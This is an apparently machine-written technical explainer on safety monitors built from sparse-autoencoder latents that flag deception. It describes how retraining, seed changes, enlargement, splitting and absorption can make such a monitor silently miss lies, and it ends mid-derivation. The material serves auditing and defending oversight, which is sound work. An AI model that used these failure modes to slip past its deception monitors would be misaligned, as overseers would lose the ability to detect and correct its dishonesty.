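# Safety monitors and audits when sparse-autoencoder dictionaries change

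## Safety monitors built on sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the output of one unit, called a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program or a flattering tone. Researchers have applied SAEs to language models since about 2023. One proposed use is a safety monitor, which tracks a latent that seems to respond to deception or refusal and flags the text when that latent becomes active. But training the SAE again can move the deception latent to a different position in the list, split it into several latents or fail to produce it. In any of these cases, neither the monitor nor an audit based on it applies to the new SAE.

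In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents that responded to lying, secrecy, power-seeking and biological weapons. They hoped such latents might one day reliably reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. But they warned that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety, since a model may represent the idea of a lie without telling one, for example when it processes a spy novel. Most papers in the field call latents "features", a word that also refers to the concepts themselves.

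### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for every token, called the activation or hidden state. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on blocking harmful side effects of fine-tuning, writes the hidden state at layer L and token t for input text x as h_{L,t}(x), computed in one fixed checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). In the models that *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) examined, h has between 3,584 and 4,096 entries.

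Single units inside a model seldom have one meaning, because the same unit is active in quite different contexts. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about why. The first is that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The second is that the model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If both hold, an activation is roughly a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and an SAE is an attempt to recover that set.

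Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the SAE as two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder scores each latent j by multiplying h by row j of the matrix W_enc and adding the bias b_enc. The function σ then sets most scores to zero, which leaves z, a list of nonnegative numbers with many more entries than h. Entry z_j is the activation of latent j. The decoder reconstructs h from z. Each column of W_dec is a latent's direction, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each weighted by its z_j, plus a constant b_dec. One trained SAE, with all its latents and their directions, is called a dictionary.

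Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty, weighted by α, that grows as more latents become active or as they become more strongly active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that, for a given training method and dictionary size, using fewer active latents usually makes the reconstruction less faithful. Neither term includes deception or any other concept. Researchers hope that interpretable latents will emerge as a by-product, but the loss does not reward a latent for firing on every lie.

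Designs differ mainly in σ. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, usually with a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. TopK, used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU zeroes scores below a threshold θ_j, learned separately for each latent, and leaves higher scores unchanged.

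Under TopK, a latent that a monitor watches can output zero even though its own score has not changed, because k other latents scored higher on that token. Under JumpReLU, the threshold θ_j is part of the dictionary and is separate from the alarm level that the monitor's operator chooses later.

### How a latent gets its label

The latents in a finished dictionary are numbered but have no names. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, too many for people to inspect, so language models write most labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this. They ran a dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. A second language model then saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and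 their strengths listed, and wrote a short description. To score the description, they gave it to a model with a new mix of excerpts and asked which ones would activate the latent.

A latent's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest excerpts tends to give a specific description that fits them but misses much of what else the latent fires on. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths can make the description too broad to be informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, using up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quartile of activation strength. In that paper, two models write one-sentence descriptions and test each other's, partly on excerpts where the latent doesn't fire but another latent with a similar direction does.

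A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead start with prompts and search for matching latents. Templeton and colleagues wrote prompts that contained the concept and "negative" prompts that did not, then kept the latents that fired on all of the former and none of the latter. The negative prompts matter because the most active latents on any single prompt often respond to its punctuation or syntax. A search for a deception latent might pair true and false answers to the same question. Automatic labels still helped the researchers identify each candidate quickly, and they compare such a label to a "variable name".

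Like a variable name, a latent's label may not match its contents and need not be unique. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, latent 126458 of a layer-17 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B is labeled "various elements and attributes of software package documentation". A small OpenAI model wrote this label, and the site shows it without a score. Latent 58027 of the same dictionary is labeled "references to software documentation and APIs". Someone who recorded only "the software documentation latent" could not tell later which of the two they had used. Neuronpedia's own identifiers avoid this problem by combining the model, SAE and index.

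Two kinds of test go beyond a latent's label. Behavioural validation checks whether the latent fires on confirmed cases of a behaviour and not on matched controls. Causal validation adds or removes the latent's direction while the model runs and measures how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did a good deal of causal validation. In their behavioural tests, they could estimate how often the concept was present when a latent fired, but had more difficulty measuring how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. That reliability matters at least as much for a safety monitor, because a lie that doesn't make the latent fire won't be flagged for review.

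### The monitor and its five dependencies

Suppose a company wants to watch its chat model for deception. Its engineers train a dictionary, called A, with 65,536 latents on activations from layer 20. They search it with contrasting prompts and settle on latent 4,817, which a labelling model has described as "deception". The monitor (an invented one, like all its figures) follows a one-line rule:

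flag the reply if z_4817 > τ on any token, with τ = 2.0

A reply on which the latent peaks at 3.1 goes to a human reviewer. A reply on which it peaks at 1.4 passes.

A monitor can check whether a latent exceeds τ on any token or only on the last one. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on latents to recognise prompts about biological weapons. They compared using each latent's maximum over the whole text with using its value at the last token. At the same τ, the maximum flags every text that the last token does and possibly more, so this setting should be recorded with τ. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs on artificial data, counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. It measures precision, the share of firings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires.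 Raising τ above zero usually increases precision, but it can lower recall and never raises it.

The rule's output depends on five components, and changing any one of them can alter the output even if the other four stay the same.

| Component | Setting in the invented monitor | If only this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | The version saved in March | The same text produces different activations |
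| Layer | 20 | The encoder receives vectors unlike those it trained on |
| Dictionary | A, with 65,536 latents | Row 4,817 of the encoder holds other weights |
| Index j | 4,817 | The monitor reads a different latent |
| Threshold τ | 2.0 | More or fewer replies cross the line |

A latent's index is only its position in one dictionary file. Paulo and Belrose (2025) give a short argument for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Shuffling the rows of a dictionary's encoder and rearranging the columns of its decoder to match produces a copy that computes exactly the same reconstructions from the same latents, but every latent may have a new index. In the shuffled copy, index 4,817 might hold a latent for percentage signs, and the monitor would keep running and flagging replies without any error message.

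A threshold is also specific to its dictionary. If we halve the encoder weights and bias of latent 4,817 in a ReLU dictionary and double its decoder column, the reconstruction stays the same, but the reply that peaked at 3.1 now peaks at 1.55 and passes. Standard training recipes prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of each decoder column. Dictionaries still differ in how their makers scale the model's activations before encoding and in how much the sparsity penalty shrinks the latent activations, so a τ copied from one dictionary to another can correspond to a different feature strength.

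A supervised probe is a classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled activations to detect one named property. It doesn't need two of the five components, the dictionary and the index, but it still depends on the checkpoint, the layer and a threshold, as well as the labelled examples. Bricken and colleagues treat probes on raw activations as a strong baseline against which any monitor built on latents has to be justified.

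### Events that change a dictionary or its meaning

The company's engineers may retrain dictionary A, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. The loss has many local optima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Index 4,817 in the new dictionary therefore has no connection with index 4,817 in the old one. The deception latent may now be at index 51,230, and the engineers can look for it by comparing directions. It may also have no close counterpart in the new dictionary, as Paulo and Belrose found for a substantial share of latents.

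Changing the dictionary's size can cause other failures. In a larger dictionary, the deception latent may split into several narrower ones, such as one for bluffing in games and another for false sales claims. Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent survives and may keep its label, but it does not fire on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower latent fires instead. In a smaller dictionary, several concepts may have to share a latent. If the new dictionary has only 4,096 latents, index 4,817 does not exist, but this failure is the easiest to notice because the software will stop with an error.

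Whether a retrained dictionary has a deception latent can depend on its new training data. Templeton and colleagues observed that a concept tends to get its own latent only if it appears often enough in the text, and Bricken and colleagues oversampled biology to get finer biological latents. The kind of text also matters. The training data for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries included no transcripts in the chat format that the model uses with customers. If the invented dictionary A was trained on novels and news, latent 4,817 might respond to written accounts of deceit but be much less sensitive to an assistant that misstates its own actions. Retraining on chat logs could improve the latent, move it, or replace it with something else that gets the same label.

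When the model is updated instead, the dictionary file can stay the same. Index 4,817 still points to the same encoder row and direction, but the activations that reach it come from altered weights. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* trains a dictionary of 256 latents on a base model, freezes it, and passes the activations of every later fine-tuning checkpoint through it. The indices stay comparable across checkpoints, but someone has to check the assumption that each latent still responds to the same concept.

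The alternative is to update the dictionary along with the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduced public dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, every SAE trained on a pretrained model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version. Because fine-tuning starts from the earlier weights, a latent is more likely to keep its index than it would be after training from scratch, though the loss doesn't penalize a change of index.

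### Repeating an audit and replicating it

Suppose an outside auditor runs the hypothetical monitor over 10,000 archived replies and reports that it flagged 212. A year later, someone could check that figure in two different ways.

Repeating the audit means running it again with the same frozen model, dictionary and data. The result should again be 212, apart from rounding differences between machines. Replicating the audit means running it with a newly trained dictionary. For the reasons above, the auditor cannot reuse index 4,817 or the threshold of 2.0, but can reuse the prompts for finding a deception latent, the test for accepting one, and the method of setting τ. The auditor then checks whether the new monitor flags roughly the same replies as the old one.

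A frozen dictionary file secures the first of these, provided that the checkpoint and the archived replies also survive. Recording and fixing the exact version of every such component is called pinning, and published dictionaries make it fairly easy. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page, for instance, gives code that loads a dictionary by release name and SAE identifier. Access through a company's server is less dependable. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire added a notice to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that it had deprecated the demonstration interface and API for its SAEs. There is no guarantee that an audit that relied solely on that service for its dictionary can be rerun.

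Rerunning an audit with a frozen file cannot show that its finding replicates. If latent 4,817 actually responds to courtroom drama, the pinned audit will flag the same courtroom scenes and return 212 every time. Only a new dictionary can show whether the finding depended on one training run. Even then, a mismatch needs interpretation, because the original latent may have been an artifact of its random seed, or the new dictionary may have divided a real concept differently.

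## Retraining a dictionary with a new random seed

The simplest test of a dictionary is to train it twice on the same activations and change only the seed. If an SAE recovered a fixed set of concepts, the two dictionaries would contain the same latents in a different order. Several groups have run this experiment, and the share of latents that appear in both dictionaries ranges from most to almost none. That share depends on the SAE's design and training, and on what the researchers count as the same latent.

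### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Researchers match latents by comparing their directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it twice on each pair of dictionaries, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same counterpart in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

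The encoder half of this rule matters for monitoring because two latents with similar decoder columns can still fire on different texts. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a shared latent isn't necessarily a copy. But the similarities formed distinct high and low clusters, so a cut-off between them is reasonable.

The main experiment used two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of a feedforward block (one of the two parts of a layer) in Pythia-160M, a small open research model. Training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a Meta model about fifty times larger, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

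Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M to test whether a few more runs would find the latents that each run misses. With nine dictionaries in total, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

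Labels were a poor guide to which latents would return. Paulo and Belrose labelled every latent in two of the dictionaries and scored each label on 100 texts where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. Latents found in more runs scored better on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these, labelled as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a label about characters inside longer words. The pair was chosen to be striking, but it shows that an engineer can't take a convincing label for latent 4,817 as a sign that another run would produce it.

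Other controls cast further doubt on label scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that several SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many labels still scored highly, but hardly any of the latents reappeared reliably when they retrained the SAEs with a new seed.

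### Reappearance across 96 dictionaries

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent reappeared once. To estimate how often each latent reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of the ordinary GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They used one dictionary as the anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent whose decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that latent's. On average, an anchor latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

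Few latents were close to that average. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of latents in this TopK setting were stable and 10% were unstable.

Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44%, and their labels more often described spelling than meaning. Among well-scored labels, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 sorted 100 labels it had not seen, half from each group, into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy. On retraining, latents for the letters "Tor" at the start of a word tend to vanish, while latents for expressions of purpose such as "so as to" tend to return.

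Unstable latents also contributed little to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples of latents and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions when the model ran on it. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures.

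They then tested whether the unstable latents, those that fail to reappear, have anything in common across runs. The unstable latents of one run together occupied a limited region of activation space, and the main directions of that region also accurately described the unstable latents of other runs. Different sets of latents can describe the same region, just as infinitely many pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A test with artificial data produced the same pattern. Of 100 known concepts in a 32-dimensional space, 20 lay in a single plane, and the SAEs' latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 reappeared almost always. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

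A monitor that reads one latent could fail in such a region even though the new dictionary preserves the information. Suppose the old deception latent peaks at 2.4 on some reply, above the invented threshold of 2.0. The new dictionary has two latents in the same plane, each 50 degrees from the old direction and on opposite sides of it. Neither counts as a match, because the cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64. If both fire equally and their decoder columns have length 1, activations of 1.87 in each reconstruct the old signal. A monitor that applies the old threshold to either one would let the reply pass.

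### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

The two headline figures are the same kind of quantity, because a reappearance rate averaged over latents is also the expected share of one dictionary that another run would match. But the experiments had little in common, so the difference between the figures does not by itself show a dispute over how stable SAEs are, or progress between 2025 and 2026.

| | Paulo and Belrose, 30% | Gerasimov and colleagues, 75% |
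|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of a feedforward block | Hidden state after layer 7 |
| Latents | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Weights compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing | One-to-one | Several latents may have the same match |

The pairing method, in the last row, explains very little of the gap, because both groups tried the alternative and got nearly the same matches. Dropping the encoder condition makes the test easier to pass. The smaller dictionary probably also raises overlap, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents.

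In the closest comparison between the two papers, on near-identical Pythia-160M models with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found about 10% of latents unstable, while Paulo and Belrose found that 35% appeared in only one of nine runs. The difference could come from the encoder condition or from reading the hidden state instead of a feedforward block. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids part of this problem by reporting three measures for the same dictionaries: the average best cosine, the share of latents with a best cosine above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

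### PW-MCC and the random baseline

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose that researchers routinely report a single stability score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with F latents each,

PW-MCC = (1/F) Σ |cos(a_i, a′_m(i))|

Here a_i is the decoder column of latent i in the first dictionary, and a′_m(i) is the column of its partner in the second. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing m that maximizes the sum. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, ignoring order, scale and sign.

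PW-MCC averages the cosines of matched pairs without applying a threshold, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents return. Three pairs with cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 have a PW-MCC of 0.72, and two of them pass the 0.7 rule. Three pairs at 0.69 have nearly the same PW-MCC, but none of them passes.

Chance also raises the score. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine close to zero, but the best match among F candidates will have a higher one, roughly √(2 ln F / d). For 16,384 latents in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, that is about 0.16. The baseline is higher in smaller spaces. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on arithmetic. The average best cosine between its TopK dictionaries reached 0.73, numerically close to Song and colleagues' best results but only 2.44 times the score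 expected from random dictionaries. On the larger Pythia-410M, the ratio was between 4.3 and 4.7.

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well before its latents become reproducible. In Liu's arithmetic model, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes short training runs in which reconstruction appeared to have converged but the similarity of decoder columns was within 1.5% of the random baseline. A team that stops training when the loss levels off could build its monitor on latents that match another run's only about as well as chance.

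Agreement can overstate stability when two dictionaries share a starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026), which presents a method for improving agreement between seeds, attributes the apparent stability of one rival method to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similar latents in two of those dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that a run with a new seed would find them.

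### Whether TopK dictionaries are stable

Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and TopK and its close variant BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, with TopK at about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found the opposite on GPT-2, where ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable. With about 62 latents active per token, 0.3% of their ReLU dictionary's latents were unstable, compared with 10% for TopK at k = 64. However, the ReLU dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

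The first version of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) obscured this conflict by attributing the 30% overlap to "Standard SAEs", its term for the ReLU design. But Paulo and Belrose's main dictionaries used TopK. The 2026 version cites the 30% without naming a design.

The two groups also selected and trained their dictionaries differently. For each design, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their 0.80 is what TopK can reach with tuning. Their ReLU dictionaries also contained many latents that almost never fired, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training term that revives silent latents, which may be one reason their ReLU dictionaries did so well. Applying both measures to one set of dictionaries would show how much of the disagreement is due to measurement.

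Song and colleagues also draw on a theorem about sparse representations. It implies that two dictionaries must be identical, up to order and scale, if both use exactly k latents per input, both reconstruct the data perfectly, and neither can produce the same output from two different sets of activations. The guarantee relies on a suitable collection of k × C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from F. For 16,384 latents and k = 64, that number has more than 360 digits, while the Pythia dictionaries were trained on 500 million tokens. Smaller collections may suffice in practice, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this condition on real activations. They present their 0.80 as an empirical result that the theorem does not guarantee.

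Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that it may not be possible to say whether TopK dictionaries in general are stable across seeds. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M with three seeds and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, more than two thirds of the latents never fired, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. That setting is extreme for a model whose hidden state has 512 entries, but Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, also found that stability falls as k rises.

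Longer training helped at the two lower settings. At k = 64, the stable share of the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. But longer training doesn't seem to solve the problem completely, since the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 setting levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

All these percentages may somewhat overstate how well retrained dictionaries match. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all fed the data to every run in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. A company that retrains its dictionary a year later is unlikely to keep the same order.

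### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from one run which latents would reappear after retraining. They computed six statistics for each latent, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much reconstruction worsens without it. A simple classifier using all six reached an AUROC of 0.869. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5. Firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

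Neighbour crowding was the best single statistic, at 0.816. It is the average cosine between a latent's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a crowded region leaves each run more freedom in placing its latents.

Two checks tested whether crowding simply makes it easier to find some match above 0.7. The first compared activations across the test text. A stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match and almost no correlation with those of the second-best candidate. The second check rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. This suggests that chance adds almost nothing to percentages based on the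 0.7 rule, though it does add to averages such as PW-MCC.

The classifier also worked on larger models. After training on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.831 of a classifier trained on that model's own latents. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the statistics to fit the new model, which raised the score to 0.772.

An engineer could use such a classifier to choose between two candidate deception latents. But Lim and colleagues excluded every latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 per million). About a sixth of the latents in Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionary fired less often, and a latent for a rare kind of lie could easily be among them.

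### What a panel of latents loses

A monitor may combine several latents, and each added latent raises the chance of losing at least one. If a monitor uses five latents, and each independently has the same probability p of having a match in the next dictionary, the chance that all five have matches is p⁵.

| Probability p for each latent | All five survive | At least one survives | Expected survivors |
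|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24% | 99.9% | 3.75 |
| 0.42 | 1.3% | 93% | 2.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 83% | 1.5 |

The last two rows mean that retraining nearly always breaks a monitor whose rule needs all five latents. A rule that raises a flag when any one of them fires would usually keep running, but it would miss anything that only the lost latents detected.

The 24% is an average over possible panels, and few real panels would be near it. Five latents that each reappear 95% of the time all survive 77% of the time. If one member reappears in only 5% of runs, the panel survives at most 5% of the time. Independence is also only an assumption. Latents for related concepts may depend on the same region of activation space and survive or vanish together. In the extreme case, five latents with p = 0.75 would all survive 75% of the time.

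A company could estimate p for its own latents by retraining, but two extra runs would give only a rough estimate. A latent with a true rate of 0.75 has a 56% chance of matching in both runs, and one with a rate of 0.95 has a 90% chance. With ten extra runs, the chances of matching in every run fall to 6% and 60%, which separates the two latents much better but requires training ten more dictionaries.

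### Whether unstable latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor may lose nothing important, because the latents that vanish mostly respond to spelling and contribute little to the model. The labels support part of this. If latent 4,817 responds to the meaning of a false claim rather than its spelling, it resembles the stable latents more than the unstable ones.

The measurements of effect support the reply much less, because reconstruction error and next-token loss are averages over all tokens. A latent might fire on only one token in a million, when an assistant lies about having deleted a file. If removing that latent doubles the reconstruction error on that token, the average error rises by about one part in a million, so the latent would look almost worthless even if it detected every such lie. Removing four unstable latents for every stable one corrects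 for a difference in average firing rates, but gives no extra weight to the tokens a monitor is meant to catch.

Rare latents also seem to be less reproducible. Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs from two TopK dictionaries by how often they fired. The 127 rarest pairs, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. They warn that a consistency score can favour common patterns over rare but significant ones. Lim and colleagues found frequency a weak predictor of reproducibility, but they had already excluded the rarest latents.

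None of these experiments selected latents for deception or refusal and then measured how often they returned, so the value of p for a safety monitor is unknown. A company would have to measure it on the latents it uses, even if the average for the whole dictionary were high.

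## Splitting and absorption when a dictionary is enlarged

A company that retrains its dictionary will often want a larger one, because more latents usually give a more faithful reconstruction and finer distinctions. Retraining with a new seed alone changes many latents, and enlarging the dictionary creates two further problems for a monitor, splitting and absorption.

### What a larger dictionary adds and divides

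Researchers had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true list of concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They copied latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the copied latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now counted it twice.

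Latents were sorted by cosine similarity, which predicted the outcome fairly well, because trying every combination would have taken too long. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The other 57% of latents did have a counterpart, compared with 94% between dictionaries of equal size, so most of the mismatch came from the change in size.

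Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely matched several latents in a smaller one, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to describe a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, although they add no information.

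To look for latents that combine simpler directions, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of a 49,152-latent dictionary. It approximated each column as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The directions for the Albert Einstein column included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's directions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the sums captured only 55% of the variance in the columns.

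Enlarging the invented dictionary A could make its deception latent a better or worse detector. When Leask and colleagues used the best single latent as a classifier on eight tasks, such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews, accuracy did not rise steadily with dictionary size. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. They tested two fairly small models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

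### The first-letter experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its concept. To measure this, they used the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known for every input. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a few examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word such as "dog", which the model had to continue with D. They recorded the activation at the word "dog" and ran it through Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

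They trained 26 supervised probes, one per letter, by logistic regression on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. No dictionary's latents matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries where few latents fired per token, and low precision and high recall where many fired.

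Splitting explained part of the gap. Chanin and colleagues detected it with k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only the k most useful latents. They raised k one step at a time and counted a split whenever the next latent increased F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, latent 7112 fired on words with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on words with a capital "L". Going from one latent to two raised F1 for that letter by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. An engineer who finds both latents can monitor both.

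Absorption was harder to see. In a layer-3 dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

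The researchers ran an ablation test to check whether the model used that information. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25 letters. For "short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the latent's component along the S probe and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model was still using the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary now stored this fact in the latent for "short".

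From this test they built a measure:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all of the letter's own latents are inactive, and one other latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. It also occurred in dictionaries, some of them TopK, that they trained on two other models.

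The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where several latents together take over from the general latent and words where the general latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token and ablation at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. This would work at any layer but would no longer show that the model uses the information.

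### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept implies another. Suppose the directions for deception, f₁, and for false sales claims, f₂, are perpendicular and each have length 1. Every false sales claim is deceptive, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. An SAE without absorption has one latent for each direction, and both fire at strength 1. If the penalty is the sum of the latent activations, the penalty here is 2.

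The SAE can reconstruct the same activation with one latent if the sales latent's decoder column becomes f₁ + f₂ and the deception latent's encoder row becomes f₁ − f₂. On a false sales claim, the deception latent then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the sales latent alone supplies both directions. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1. If training fixes the length of decoder columns at 1, the sales latent has to fire at √2, so the penalty is √2, which is still less than 2.

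Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both concepts occur and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one does. The expected penalty is then

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

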